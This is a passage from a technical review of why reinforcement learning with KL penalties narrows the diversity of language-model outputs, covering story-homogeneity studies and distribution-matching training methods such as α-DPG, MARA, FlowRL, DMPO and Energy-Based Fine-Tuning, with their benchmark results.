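GX-Chen and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter model to produce 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either answer and 0 for anything else. Across many values of β, in all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers. In most of these runs it gave 1, which it had favoured before training.

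The effect was much weaker when a small chat model was trained on open-ended questions against a learned reward model. An index of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.193. The average number of functionally distinct answers fell from 4.01 to 3.96 under one standard algorithm and 3.88 under another, well within the margin of error. Variety in wording rose. The formula describes the end point of training, and real training runs usually stop long before reaching it.

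### Narrowing through sampling noise

The formula doesn't fully explain the experiment with 1 and 2. Both answers earned the same reward, so training should have kept their original ratio, yet nearly every run lost one of them, and not always the less likely one. In an October 2026 paper, Huang and colleagues identify a process that could explain this.

Suppose a model repeatedly samples its own responses and trains on them, with the same reward for every response. On average, this doesn't change how often it gives each response, since none has an advantage. But each update uses a limited sample, which will contain a little too much of some responses and too little of others. For example, if a model gives responses *a* and *b* equally often, one noisy update might move it to 60/40 or 40/60 with equal chance. The average frequency of *a* is still 50%, but the entropy has fallen from 1 bit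 to 0.97 in both cases. The next sample comes from the altered model, so nothing pulls the proportions back, and the losses of entropy tend to accumulate.

Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy can't rise in such an update, and that it falls if the updates vary at all. The proof requires entropy to be concave in the model's parameters along the path of the update. Entropy is always concave in the probabilities, but a neural network's parameters affect its probabilities in complicated ways, so the condition may not always hold.

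The theory predicts that entropy will fall on average even when every response gets a reward of −1, which penalises common responses most often because the model samples them most often. Under this reward, occasional large drops in entropy should outweigh the frequent small rises. An experiment showed such drops, which supports the theory. In ordinary reinforcement learning, standard techniques for reducing noise also slowed the loss of entropy, while the final reward on the training set was similar.

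Entropy can fall without any loss of variety among good outputs. In the maths experiments in the same paper, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones, so a model that made fewer mistakes lost entropy even if its correct solutions stayed equally varied. A story-writing model that stopped producing incoherent stories would lose entropy in the same way. Researchers have to compare the good stories with each other to find out whether their variety is shrinking.

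### How similar are the stories?

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compared ten models with human writers from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts. For each of 44 prompts, the study used two human stories of 200 to 300 words, posted within 15 minutes of each other so that the second writer was unlikely to have copied the first. Each model also wrote two stories per prompt. A judge then chose which of two candidate stories had a narrative more similar to that of a reference story.

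Human annotators judged 100 of these sets and agreed with each other 86% of the time. When the reference came from a model and the candidates came from a person and a different model, the annotators chose the other model's story 91% of the time. For the full comparison of 53,240 sets, the researchers used GPT-5 to extract each story's themes, actions and outcomes, then automatically measured how similar these were. This method agreed with the human annotators 82% of the time.

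When one candidate story came from the same model as the reference story, the automatic judge chose it 80% to 90% of the time for nearly all the larger models, and 73.9% of the time for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. When people wrote both the reference and one candidate, the judge chose the human candidate only 30.8% of the time, so a human story was usually closer to a model's than to another person's. Thennal and Hatzel conclude that the leading models write something like an average human story.

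The comparison favours people in one respect, because the two human stories came from different authors, while both model stories came from the same model. One person writing twice might also repeat themselves. But this difference in authorship can't explain why stories by different models resembled each other more than they resembled human stories.

Checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 give some evidence about the cause. The version after supervised fine-tuning repeated itself least of all ten models, at 62.6%, and the versions after DPO and reinforcement learning repeated themselves more. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random, from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced the fine-tuned version's self-similarity from 99.2% to 76.9%, as measured by a separate automatic judge. It had little effect on the two later versions, which is what a sharply peaked distribution would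 produce. In the two-response example with a β of 0.1, the temperature would have to reach 10 to bring response a back from 98% to 60%, and ordinary prose would be incoherent at that setting.

Asking for variety didn't solve the problem either. Thennal and Hatzel had models take turns, showed each one all the earlier model stories for the prompt, and asked it for a story as different as possible. The models repeated themselves less, but their stories were still much closer to each other than to human ones.

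A plot is only one respect in which texts can be alike. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, a November study, applied 25 measures to responses from 18 models. They covered meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style, and the prompts were 279 open-ended requests. For each measure, the researchers calculated

(random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model),

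where the random distance comes from pairs of responses drawn from all prompts and models. A score of 1 means that two models differ no more than two responses from one model, and a score of 0 means that they differ as much as random pairs.

| Measure | Within a model | Between models | Random pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embedding) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Meaning, sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
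| Length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.433 |
| Shared word sequences | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Type of opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

Models tend to express similar content in different words, lengths and formats. The high score for overall meaning should be read with caution because it is adjusted against random pairs, which usually answer different prompts and so differ in topic. Before that adjustment, responses from different models are about 1.7 times as far apart in meaning as responses from the same model. Embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers, also miss much of what readers notice. In a study with eight annotators, embedding similarity had only a moderate correlation with judgements of meaning (0.417) and no significant correlation with judgements of form.

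Qiu and colleagues also compared models from five families released between 2024 and 2026. Responses from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while responses from different models moved further apart on 14 of 21. The models' sizes and designs changed over the same period, so the trend has no single clear cause.

The study's more informative comparison follows two sets of models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through post-training. The distance in overall meaning between them fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning, while their openings, closings and use of headers became more distinct. The formula for π* allows both changes because each set has its own reward and reference model. Two rewards that favour the same content will make the models more similar in meaning, while differences in format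 that neither reward penalises can persist or grow. But both sets come from the Allen Institute for AI, and similarities in their training data may account for some of the convergence.

### If one output is best, why produce anything else?

Some researchers dispute that narrowing is a fault. One argument, made in the comments on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a forum post based on Korbak, Perez and Buckley's paper, is that if one output is best, a model should produce it every time. An average can't exceed its largest value, so mixing in other outputs can only lower the expected reward. On this view, a model that is unsure which output is best should give the one that looks best given what it knows.

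On this view, a person who wants ten different ideas has a different goal. The value of the tenth idea depends on the first nine, and a reward that took account of this would produce variety without a penalty for leaving the reference model. Staying close to web text is a crude substitute, because it doesn't guarantee that ten samples will differ in useful ways. The commenters who take this view still see the KL penalty as a practical way to keep training stable and the reward model accurate.

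The objection is right for many tasks. Someone who asks for a sum, a working program or the date of a treaty gains nothing from a random choice between the best answer and a worse one. The same is true of an agent choosing its next action. Xiao and colleagues accept this and require preference matching only for prompts with no single correct answer.

The objection doesn't hold when outputs are equally good. If readers value a lighthouse story and a railway story equally, a model that gives only the lighthouse story earns no more reward than one that gives both, so even a slight benefit from variety justifies giving both. Names, settings, opening lines and choices between synonyms often involve ties or near-ties. When β is small, a tiny error in the estimated reward can break a tie and decide what nearly every user receives.

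Divided readers are a harder case. In the 60/40 example, a model that always gives a will satisfy 60% of readers. A model that matches the readers' proportions will satisfy only 52%, because it gives many people the response they like less. The objection therefore holds when a model gives one answer to one unknown reader, and finding out what the reader wants would help more than randomness. The result changes if each reader sees two responses. Always giving a still satisfies only 60%, while two independent draws from the matching model include the preferred response for 76% of readers, and one of each would satisfy everyone. The case for variety is therefore strong for brainstorming, lists of drafts, and stories that many people will read side by side. It is weaker for a question about public opinion, where a model can report that readers are split 60 to 40.

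Uncertainty about the reward is a better reason for caution than for variety. The outputs with the highest estimated scores tend to include those that the reward model overrates most, so one commenter defends staying close to existing text as protection against bad feedback. This argument is strong for fiction, where standard reward models agreed with trained annotators only slightly more often than chance on WritingPreferenceBench. If a model gives everyone its top-scoring story, any mistake in that score also affects everyone. The argument is weak where a program can check the answer.

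The same commenter gives another reason to keep a distribution when the aim is prediction. A model that simulates survey respondents, or the replies a forum post would attract, is wrong if it always produces the most popular answer or reply, even when its users prefer reading it.

The commenters propose including diversity in the reward. A reward that falls when an output resembles earlier ones depends on more than the output being scored, so the developer has to choose an objective that specifies what a good set of outputs looks like.

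## Matching a distribution defined by a reward

A developer who wants variety can use a reward to specify how often a model should give each response, instead of training the model to maximize the reward. The developer first defines a target distribution, usually by reweighting the outputs of an existing model, and then trains the model to match it. The reward still scores one text at a time, but the developer can calculate the proportions it implies and change them before training.

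### Constraints on averages

Khalifa and colleagues, who tried to make half of a model's biographies about women, begin with features of a text, written φ₁(y), φ₂(y) and so on. One feature might be 1 if a biography is about a woman and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses an average for each feature, such as 0.5. Many distributions have the chosen averages, and exactly one of them is closest to the original model in KL divergence. It has the form

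p(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + …) / Z,

where each λ is a weight and Z is the normalising constant, the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The ideal model under the standard penalised objective has the same form, with r/β in place of the λ terms, but here an algorithm computes the weights from the chosen averages. It draws many texts from the original model, multiplies each text's influence by the exponential factor, and adjusts the weights until the averages match the chosen ones. For the biographies, λ is about 2.5, so each biography of a woman counts 12.5 times.

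The formula gives the relative probability of any two texts, but it doesn't provide a way to generate texts from p. For that, Khalifa and colleagues train a language model with a method called distributional policy gradient (DPG). A proposal model q writes a text, and the update makes that text more probable in the trained model, with a strength of

π_ref(y) exp(λ₁φ₁(y) + …) / q(y).

This ratio is an importance weight, and it is large for texts that are more probable under the target than under q. The proposal q starts as the original model, and the algorithm replaces it with the trained model whenever the trained model is closer to the target than q is. If q matched the target, all the weights would be equal, and the procedure would be supervised fine-tuning on samples from the target.

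In one experiment, Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write very positive text, as judged by a classifier. After standard reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, two sentences made up about 80% of the model's 10,000 samples. The more common one was "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" A model trained to maximise the target distribution's probability score, instead of matching the distribution, wrote that sentence all 10,000 times. The examples they print from the distribution-matching model each occurred once. Across 17 such experiments, distribution matching gave more varied text than penalised reinforcement learning but met the condition slightly less often.

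The method came closer to its goals when reducing a category's share than when increasing it. When Khalifa and colleagues set four goals at once, biographies of business people fell from 10.9% to 10.2% and those of sportspeople from 19.5% to 11.9%, both close to the goal of 10%. Biographies of artists rose from about 10% to 31.6% and those of scientists from 1.5% to about 20%, but the goal for each was 40%.

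### A target built from a pass/fail check

The target is simplest when the reward only separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and fails the other 60%. Removing the failures and rescaling the rest gives a target of 75% A and 25% B. Of all the distributions that exclude failures, this is the closest to the original model.

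Maximising expected reward alone can't single out that target, because a model that always uses A, one that always uses B and one that alternates all earn the maximum. Sampling noise can then decide which method the trained model uses. With a KL penalty and a β of 1, the ideal model uses A 48.3% of the time and B 16.1%, and fails the other 35.6%. At a β of 0.1 it almost never fails, and the split between A and B is 75 to 25. As β shrinks towards zero, the ideal model approaches the filtered target, but at exactly zero the objective scores that target no higher than any other model that always succeeds.

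### α-DPG: a dial between precision and coverage

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, presented at the ICLR conference, train models towards this filtered target. The simplest way would be to draw many responses from the original model, discard the failures and fine-tune on the rest, which minimises the forward KL divergence. Their method, α-DPG, lets the developer choose from a family of divergences instead:

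D(π, p) = (1 − Σ p(y)^(1−α) π(y)^α) / (α(1 − α)).

This becomes the forward KL divergence as α approaches 0 and the reverse KL divergence as α approaches 1. The table shows how the choice of divergence affects two imperfect models in the example.

| α | Always uses A | Keeps the 75/25 split but fails 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (forward KL) | Infinite | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
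| 1 (reverse KL) | 0.29 | Infinite |

A low α tolerates occasional failures and penalises the loss of a method. A high α does the opposite.

During training, each sampled response receives a substitute reward,

the smaller of (p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1 and 10,

where π is the current model. Suppose training has reached a model that uses A 70% of the time and B 10%, and fails 20% of the time. With α at 0, a response by method A earns 0.07, one by method B earns 1.5, and a failure earns −1, so the update strongly favours the neglected method. With α at 0.999, A and B both earn almost exactly 0 and a failure still earns −1. The substitute reward is then practically a pass/fail score, and training behaves like ordinary reward maximisation.

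Computing p(y) requires the normalising constant, which is the original model's success rate on the problem (40% in the example). Kruszewski and colleagues estimate it from the responses already generated during training, weighting each success by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the model that generated it.

They tested α-DPG on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. They trained it on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. They measured precision by the success rate of a single attempt, and coverage by the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. With α at 0.25, the model had the highest coverage of any method tested and was also more precise than the original model. With α at 0.995 or above, it matched the precision of standard reinforcement learning and typically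 kept more coverage.

GRPO, the standard method, made many medium and hard problems easy, but the trained model could no longer solve some others in 256 attempts. On one problem, all 16 proofs sampled from that model were identical. α-DPG with α set to 0.25 improved fewer problems, but only three became unsolvable within that limit. GRPO with a strong KL penalty had a similarly mild effect, so some of α-DPG's advantage over plain GRPO comes simply from staying near the original model.

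Every version of α-DPG had the same target, so the differences between them must come from the divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues' view that the target matters more than the divergence could still be right, because these models trained for only 200 steps and may have stopped well short of the target. Kruszewski and colleagues don't know whether the divergence changes the path of training or its end point, and they suggest testing this by raising α gradually during a run.

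### MARA: making good responses equally likely

The filtered target keeps the original model's three-to-one ratio of A to B. That is right if the ratio is worth keeping, but if it is an accident of the training data, the developer may want a more even split.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues get an even split by changing the reward. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), first sets a threshold for a good response. Among the good responses in a batch, it chooses as its anchor z the one that the reference model finds most probable. Every good response y then receives the reward

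r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)),

and responses below the threshold keep their original rewards. The bonus for an improbable response exactly offsets its low starting probability. In the example, with β at 0.1, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while B receives 1 + 0.1 × log 3, or about 1.11. The ideal model then uses A and B equally often. Training can proceed with any standard algorithm, and nobody has to estimate the normalising constant, because the method relies only on ratios of probabilities.

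MARA also removes differences in reward among good responses, which could help with fiction, where small differences in a learned reward are mostly error. But it equalises the probability of texts, not of ideas. If the model can phrase method A in a thousand ways and method B in ten, a flat distribution over texts uses A 99% of the time. The bonus also grows as a text becomes less probable, so a clumsy or overlong story that passes the threshold by mistake would receive a larger bonus than a natural one.

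When GX-Chen and colleagues used MARA in their test with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs produced both numbers almost equally often. They also applied it to drug-discovery models that write chemical structures as text. In one task, the number of distinct high-scoring molecules rose from 6,569 to 6,834, but broader measures of structural variety did not consistently improve.

### FlowRL: a squared loss with a learned constant

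Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, also write down a target, π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, with β at 1/15 in this notation. This is the distribution that the standard penalised objective already implies. What differs is the training loss, which comes from generative flow networks, a family of models designed to sample objects in proportion to a reward. For each response, the loss is the square of

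log Z + log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β.

If the model has reached the target, this expression is zero for every response. In the pass/fail example with β = 1, r + log π_ref − log π equals log Z, which is 0.52, for method A, method B and a failure. If the values differ, the loss raises the probability of responses whose value is too high and lowers the probability of the others.

FlowRL uses a small neural network to learn log Z for each prompt. It also divides the log-probabilities by the response's length, because long chains of reasoning otherwise made training unstable. That division changes the target. The loss is now zero when

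log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = length × (r(y)/β − log Z),

so the reward has far more influence on a long response than on a short one. With pass/fail rewards and answers of similar length, the main effect is to suppress failures more strongly. With graded rewards for stories of a thousand words, a tiny difference in score could again decide nearly everything.

In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 35.6% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with FlowRL and 32.5% when trained with GRPO. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the averages were 48.4% and 38.3%. FlowRL also scored higher on three coding benchmarks. It did worse than GRPO at both model sizes on one mathematics contest, AMC 2023, where the smaller model scored 54.5% with FlowRL and 64.5% with GRPO. When a language model rated the variety of solutions to contest problems, FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as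 the best alternative.

The learned constant does not appear to explain these gains. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with random numbers, and average mathematics accuracy went from 35.6% to 36.2%. Random values do little harm because an error in log Z pushes every response to a prompt in the same direction. Since probabilities must add up to 1, those pushes cancel on average when the responses come from the current model. A bad estimate mainly makes the updates noisier.

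Liu and colleagues therefore estimate log Z by averaging r/β + log π_ref − log π over the responses already sampled for the prompt, and limit the influence of outliers. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.9% on the same benchmarks. The method also worked on a 235-billion-parameter model, on which FlowRL failed to converge.

### DMPO: matching within a group

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, presented at the ICML conference, avoid the full normalising constant by defining a target only over the responses in one sampled group. Their method, distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), has four steps:

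1. Sample eight responses to a prompt and score them.
2. Give each response a target share proportional to exp(r/T), where T is a temperature of about 1.
3. Calculate the model's own shares from the average log-probability per token of each response.
4. Add the average squared difference between the two sets of shares, times a weight, to the GRPO loss.

Suppose a group contains three solutions by method A, one by method B and four failures, with rewards of 1 for solutions and 0 for failures. At a temperature of 1, each solution has a target share of about 18% and each failure about 7%. A solution by method B has the same share as a solution by method A, however rare B was in the original model. But A's total share is still three times B's because A occurs three times in the group. The failures together have a target share of 27%, so most of the pressure to remove them has to come from the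 GRPO term.

Li and colleagues describe the squared difference as a stable approximation to forward KL divergence, whose updates can explode when the model gives a response almost no probability. They also argue that a perfect match would make the model sample responses in proportion to exp(r/T). That holds for the averaged shares but not for the model's actual sampling probabilities, because the method divides by length, as FlowRL does.

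The main tests of DMPO use optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities. These problems have a huge number of valid solutions of differing quality, so a model that stops exploring early should produce a mediocre one. Solutions are scored by a quality ratio, which compares the model's solution with that of a conventional algorithm and counts invalid solutions as zero. DMPO scored 43.9% on the text version, NP-Bench, against GRPO's 40.1%, and 43.1% against 38.4% when the problems were presented as images. On six mathematics benchmarks, DMPO averaged 44.5%, GRPO 42.5% and FlowRL 40.2%, so another group's tests did not reproduce FlowRL's advantage over GRPO in mathematics.

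The results show better solutions but only indirect evidence of more varied ones. DMPO's outputs had lower entropy than GRPO's, which Li and colleagues interpret as confident reasoning with structured diversity. Training on the matching term alone scored 38.5%, almost the same as GRPO alone, so the gain depends on combining the two. The size of that gain is hard to judge because the comparison of variants seems to mix results from the text and image versions.

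### The methods compared

| | α-DPG | MARA | FlowRL | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Original model with failures removed | Equal probability for all good responses | Original model reweighted by exp(r/β) | exp(r/T) within a sampled group |
| Methods A and B in the example | 75% and 25% | Equal | Three to one, plus some failures | Equal share for each sampled solution |
| Distance from the target | Adjustable, from forward to reverse KL | Set by the standard algorithm, usually reverse KL | Reverse KL, through a squared loss | Squared error, added to GRPO |
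| Normalising constant | Estimated success rate | Not needed | Learned by a network | Sum over the group |
| Main tests | Lean proofs | Random numbers, molecules, chat | Mathematics and code | Optimisation and mathematics |

### Why the target is hard to reach

Importance weights work poorly when the desired responses are rare. The original biography model wrote about scientists 1.2% of the time. If a developer wants only scientists and samples from that model, about one text in 83 has a weight of 83 and the rest have a weight of zero. A batch of 64 texts has a 46% chance of containing no scientist at all. Khalifa and colleagues reduce this problem by switching their proposal, the model they sample from, to the improving model.

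The weights vary even more for long texts, because the ratio for a whole text is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the new model gives each token of a 500-token story just 1% more probability than the old one did, the story's ratio is about 145. But when Zhu and colleagues left the weights out, FlowRL's average accuracy in mathematics fell from 35.6% to 26.7%.

Most of these methods therefore cap large values, which makes them somewhat less accurate. For example, if α is 0, the current model uses method B 1% of the time and the target is 25%, α-DPG's substitute reward should be 24, but the cap reduces it to 10. The cap reduces the reward most for the rarest good responses. But Kruszewski and colleagues found that training without the cap was unstable when α was 0.5 or lower.

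A more basic limit is that the original model may rarely or never produce some good responses. Suppose it uses a third method, C, once in 10,000 attempts. The filtered target raises that only to about once in 4,000. MARA's target would use C a third of the time, but training can't reward a method it never samples, and a group of eight responses has less than a 0.1% chance of including C. Similarly, if nearly all of a model's stories are about lighthouses, most will still be about lighthouses after the bad ones are removed. The choice of reference model therefore matters, and a version from before preference training may produce a wider range of responses.

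### Evidence from open-ended tasks

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, code, optimisation problems and molecules, where a program can calculate the reward. Khalifa and colleagues worked with ordinary prose, but with simple goals, such as including a certain word or sounding positive. The closest test to creative writing is GX-Chen and colleagues' small experiment with a chat model and a learned reward model, in which they also used MARA. Because the reward model's scores have no natural cutoff, they set the threshold at an upper percentile of each batch. The table gives the results on creative questions.

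| | Score from a second reward model | Functionally distinct answers | Variety in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO, another standard algorithm | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA with forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The forward version of MARA gave the most distinct answers and the highest scores. Its lead over RLOO in distinct answers is about twice the standard error of the difference, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Variety in meaning fell about as much as it did under standard training. The scores came from a reward model instead of readers, and reward models are weak judges of creative writing.

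A filtered target for fiction would depend even more on the judge, because a wrong rejection removes a story from the target entirely. Li and colleagues say that DMPO relies on rewards a program can verify, and describe extending it to subjective or learned rewards as an open problem.

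## Matching the distribution of human writing

A target defined by a reward is only as good as the reward's scores for stories. A collection of human writing can supply the target instead, because it already contains each kind of opening, plot and sentence in some proportion. But a collection provides only samples, and the methods for reward-defined targets require the probability of any given text under the target. Nobody can calculate how likely human writers were to produce a particular story, so training has to compare a set of texts by people with a set by the model.

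### Why supervised fine-tuning falls short

Supervised fine-tuning also works from samples, and in theory it already matches the human distribution. In practice, training leaves some error, and the way models generate text magnifies it.

During fine-tuning, the model predicts each token of a human text from the tokens before it, but when it generates text, it has to continue its own words. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, explain that an early mistake changes the context for everything after it, so the model soon has to continue text unlike any it trained on. They cite a 2019 study by Braverman and colleagues, in which models became less certain about the next token the further they wrote, whereas a perfect model's uncertainty would have stayed level.

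In the blog post *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, Rosmine (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3 models on 185,000 web documents and counting two faults in their output at different temperatures. At a temperature of 1, a model samples from its own probabilities.

| | Texts with non-English characters | Texts with three sentences in a row that start with the same word |
|---|---|---|
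| Human | 0.1% | 17.4% |
| Fine-tuned model, temperature 0.7 | 1% | 53.3% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 3.2% | 43.8% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 9.1% | 29.9% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 36.5% | 16.3% |

None of these settings comes close to human writing on both counts. Lowering the temperature removes the stray characters but makes the prose repetitive.

Slips like these barely raise the fine-tuning loss. An average of one stray character every 2,200 tokens is enough to spoil 36% of 1,000-token texts. Yet giving stray characters a 1-in-2,200 probability at each step raises a model's loss by only about 0.0005 per token, when an average loss of around 2 is ordinary for web prose. Forward KL is mass-covering, so it hardly penalises a model for occasionally writing what people never would.

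Overfitting is another possible cause. Fine-tuning data usually contain one response per prompt, and a model that copies those responses too closely stops producing other good ones. *Entropic Distribution Matching for Supervised Fine-tuning of LLMs* proposes minimising reverse KL with an added entropy term. The method made the outputs of Llama-3-8B models more varied and raised their mathematics and coding scores by up to 10 points when they could make many attempts at each problem.

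Rosmine suggests, more simply, that supervised fine-tuning misses information about the distribution because it trains on individual texts. This can't fully explain the gap, since a loss averaged over individual texts still has its minimum at the full distribution. Rosmine started with instruction-tuned models, because the base models followed the prompts poorly, so some of the gap may also be left over from earlier post-training. More data did not close the gap. Results improved between a quarter and half of the data, then levelled off.

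### Measuring the distance between two sets of texts

A score averaged over single texts can't show whether the texts repeat each other. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open CDLM*, showed this by replacing a set of 512 web passages with 512 copies of one passage. Perplexity fell from 15.14 to 6.43, and entropy, which measures the variety of words within each text, rose from 5.44 to 5.74. Both changes would normally count as improvements. They also prove that, for any collection of texts of equal length, some mixture of at most three of them has exactly the same two scores as the whole collection.

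**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)**, the distance that Nieth and colleagues used with grammatical features, avoids this problem because it rises when a model's texts are too alike. Rosmine uses it with embeddings, which mainly capture what a text is about. MMD can detect only differences that appear in the chosen features. It is also insensitive to rare faults. Suppose a share ε of a model's texts are defective and the rest are perfectly human. Jiang and colleagues show that

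squared MMD = ε² × (squared MMD between the defective texts and human texts),

which is at most 2ε² with the usual kernel (the function that measures similarity). If 8% of the texts are defective, squared MMD can't exceed 0.013, and if 1% are, it can't exceed 0.0002. A measure of overall distance therefore needs separate counts of serious faults beside it.

**Token-frequency distance** compares how often each token appears in the two sets. It is the square root of

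the sum over all tokens of (share in model texts − share in human texts)².

Very common tokens dominate this sum. A rise in "the" from 5% to 5.95% of tokens adds about 11,000 times as much to the squared distance as a tenfold rise in a rare word, from 0.001% to 0.01%. In one of Rosmine's fine-tuned models, ten tokens, including "the", "is" and the full stop, accounted for 87.2% of the squared distance. An excess of "tapestry" would barely change the measure, which also takes no account of word order.

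**Feature entropy and total variation** start from labels such as genre, tone or type of ending. Entropy measures how evenly a model's texts are spread over the labels. Total variation measures how far the model's proportions are from human ones:

½ × the sum over labels of |model's share − human share|.

Higher entropy means more variety, but not necessarily a closer match to human writing. Suppose 10% of human stories are ominous, while half of a model's stories are. The model's stories have higher entropy, at 1 bit against 0.47 for the human stories, but their total variation distance from the human stories is 0.4. Both measures also usually cover one feature at a time, so they would not detect that a model wrote the right number of comic stories and the right number of first-person stories but never wrote a comic story in the first person.

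**MAUVE** sorts the embeddings of both sets of texts into clusters and compares the sets' shares in each cluster. Let P be the human shares, Q the model's shares and R a mixture of the two. Each mixture gives a point with the coordinates

exp(−c × KL(Q ‖ R)) and exp(−c × KL(P ‖ R)),

where c is a scaling constant. The first coordinate falls when the model writes kinds of text that people seldom write, and the second falls when people write kinds of text that the model seldom writes. The points trace a curve as the mixture changes, and MAUVE is the area under it. It equals 1 when the shares are identical.

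MAUVE can reveal large gaps. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) used it on Reddit comments and on messages people sent to chatbots. Base models scored 0.95 to 0.97, and instruction-tuned models scored substantially lower. But MAUVE saturates, giving nearly the top score to models that still differ noticeably from people. Rosmine's fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.997 and the 8-billion-parameter one 0.996, although the larger model did better on other measures. Differences between texts in the same cluster don't affect the score. Raising c spreads the scores out but increases the variation between runs.

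### Energy-Based Fine-Tuning: matching average features

A distance between two sets of texts can also serve as a training loss, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for each text. Energy-Based Fine-Tuning (EBFT), which Jelassi and colleagues introduced in March 2026, derives such a reward from a feature map φ, a function that turns a prompt and its completion into a long list of numbers. The numbers come from a frozen copy of the starting model, taken a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through its layers. For each prompt, the loss is

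‖average φ of the model's completions − average φ of human completions‖²,

the squared distance between the two averages.

A dataset usually has only one human completion per prompt, so the human average is unknown. The loss can use that single completion in place of the average. This raises the expected loss by the variance of human completions around their mean, but that variance doesn't depend on the model, so the expected gradient is the same.

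For each prompt, the model writes n completions, and completion j receives the reward

2 φ(completion j) · φ(human completion) − 2 × the average of φ(completion j) · φ(completion k) over the other completions k.

The dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, so it is large when the texts have similar features. The first part, the alignment term, rewards similarity to the human text. The second, the diversity term, penalises similarity to the model's other completions. The alignment term is a pointwise reward, like those in standard preference optimisation, but the diversity term makes the reward depend on the model's other completions.

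Suppose people complete a prompt with A 70% of the time and with B 30% of the time. Let φ be (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, and let p be the model's probability of A. The average alignment reward is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 for A and 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 for B. With alignment alone, the model's expected reward is

1.4p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.8p,

which is highest when p is 1. The model would write A every time, even though the reward comes entirely from human examples, three in ten of which are B.

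The diversity term subtracts 2p from A's reward and 2(1 − p) from B's. The full rewards are 1.4 − 2p for A and 2p − 1.4 for B.

| Model's share of A | Reward for A | Reward for B | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | −0.4 | More A |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | No change |
| 90% | −0.4 | 0.4 | More B |

The model settles at 70% A, where the loss, 2(p − 0.7)², is zero. This result depends on the diversity term having its full weight. Jelassi and colleagues allow developers to reduce that weight if they want outputs closer to the human references, but they note that the human distribution then no longer minimises the loss. With half the weight, the model settles at 90% A, and with two-fifths or less, it writes only A.

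An experiment with a related method supports the need for both terms. In *Representation-Space MMD for Diffusion Language Models*, Drobyshevskiy, Sudakov and colleagues (2026) trained models that refine a whole text from noise instead of writing it token by token. Without the part of the loss that pushes a model's outputs apart, the models solved fewer grade-school maths problems, and those that worked with continuous values instead of discrete tokens quickly collapsed. *Sample What You Say* (2026) uses MMD in a similar way to reward each response, aiming to teach models to sample from distributions they can already describe.

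EBFT matches only the average of each feature, so it depends on having a rich enough set of features. Suppose the only feature were tone, scored −1 for sombre, 0 for neutral and 1 for comic. If half of human stories were sombre and half comic, a model that wrote only neutral stories would match the average of 0. Jelassi and colleagues think their thousands of features come close to ruling this out. Drobyshevskiy and colleagues found that matching whole distributions of features worked better on the maths problems than matching averages.

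### EBFT's results on code and translation

Jelassi and colleagues compared EBFT with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the coding model was rewarded for passing unit tests and the translation model for word overlap with a reference translation. The coding model had 1.5 billion parameters and the translation model had 1 billion.

| | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | EBFT |
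|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems solved, one attempt | 48.4% | 48.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| Coding problems solved, 16 attempts | 71.5% | 72.8% | 75.2% | 77.1% |
| Prediction loss on held-out code (lower is better) | 0.338 | 0.289 | 0.774 | 0.207 |
| Feature-matching loss on held-out code (lower is better) | 0.361 | 0.315 | 0.442 | 0.258 |
| Translation quality | 0.644 | 0.717 | 0.697 | 0.725 |

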